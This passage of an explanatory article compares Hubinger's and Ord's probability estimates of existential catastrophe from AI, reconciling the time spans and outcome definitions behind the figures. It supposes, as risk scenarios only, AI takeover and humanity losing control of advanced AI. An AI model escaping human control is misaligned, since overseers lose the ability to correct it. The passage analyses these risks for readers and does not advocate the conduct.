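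Hubinger's number looks like Ord's but covers a tenth of the time. Axios opened its article with odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" without saying what period they covered. If the risk were the same every year, Ord's 10% over a century would be about 1% a decade, and 10% a decade would be 65% over a century (1 − 0.9^10). Neither man has reason to think the risk is so evenly spread, but even if all of Ord's 10% fell within the next ten years, Hubinger's figure would be higher. It is also a lower limit and covers extinction alone, whereas Ord's includes takeovers that people survive.

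Hubinger's likely answer to Ord's question is less clear. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction by AI within a decade above 10% must also put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century above 10%. His answer could be 11% if he thinks the danger will mostly be over by 2036, or far higher if he doesn't.

His figure also doesn't necessarily mean that he thinks AI is harder to control than Ord did. Someone who in 2020 accepted Ord's 20% chance of losing control if people build such AI, and who now sees a 50% chance of them building it within ten years, would put the risk for the coming decade at 10% without having become more pessimistic about alignment. For this to be a 10% chance of extinction, they would also have to believe that losing control means everyone dies soon afterwards, which Ord doesn't believe.
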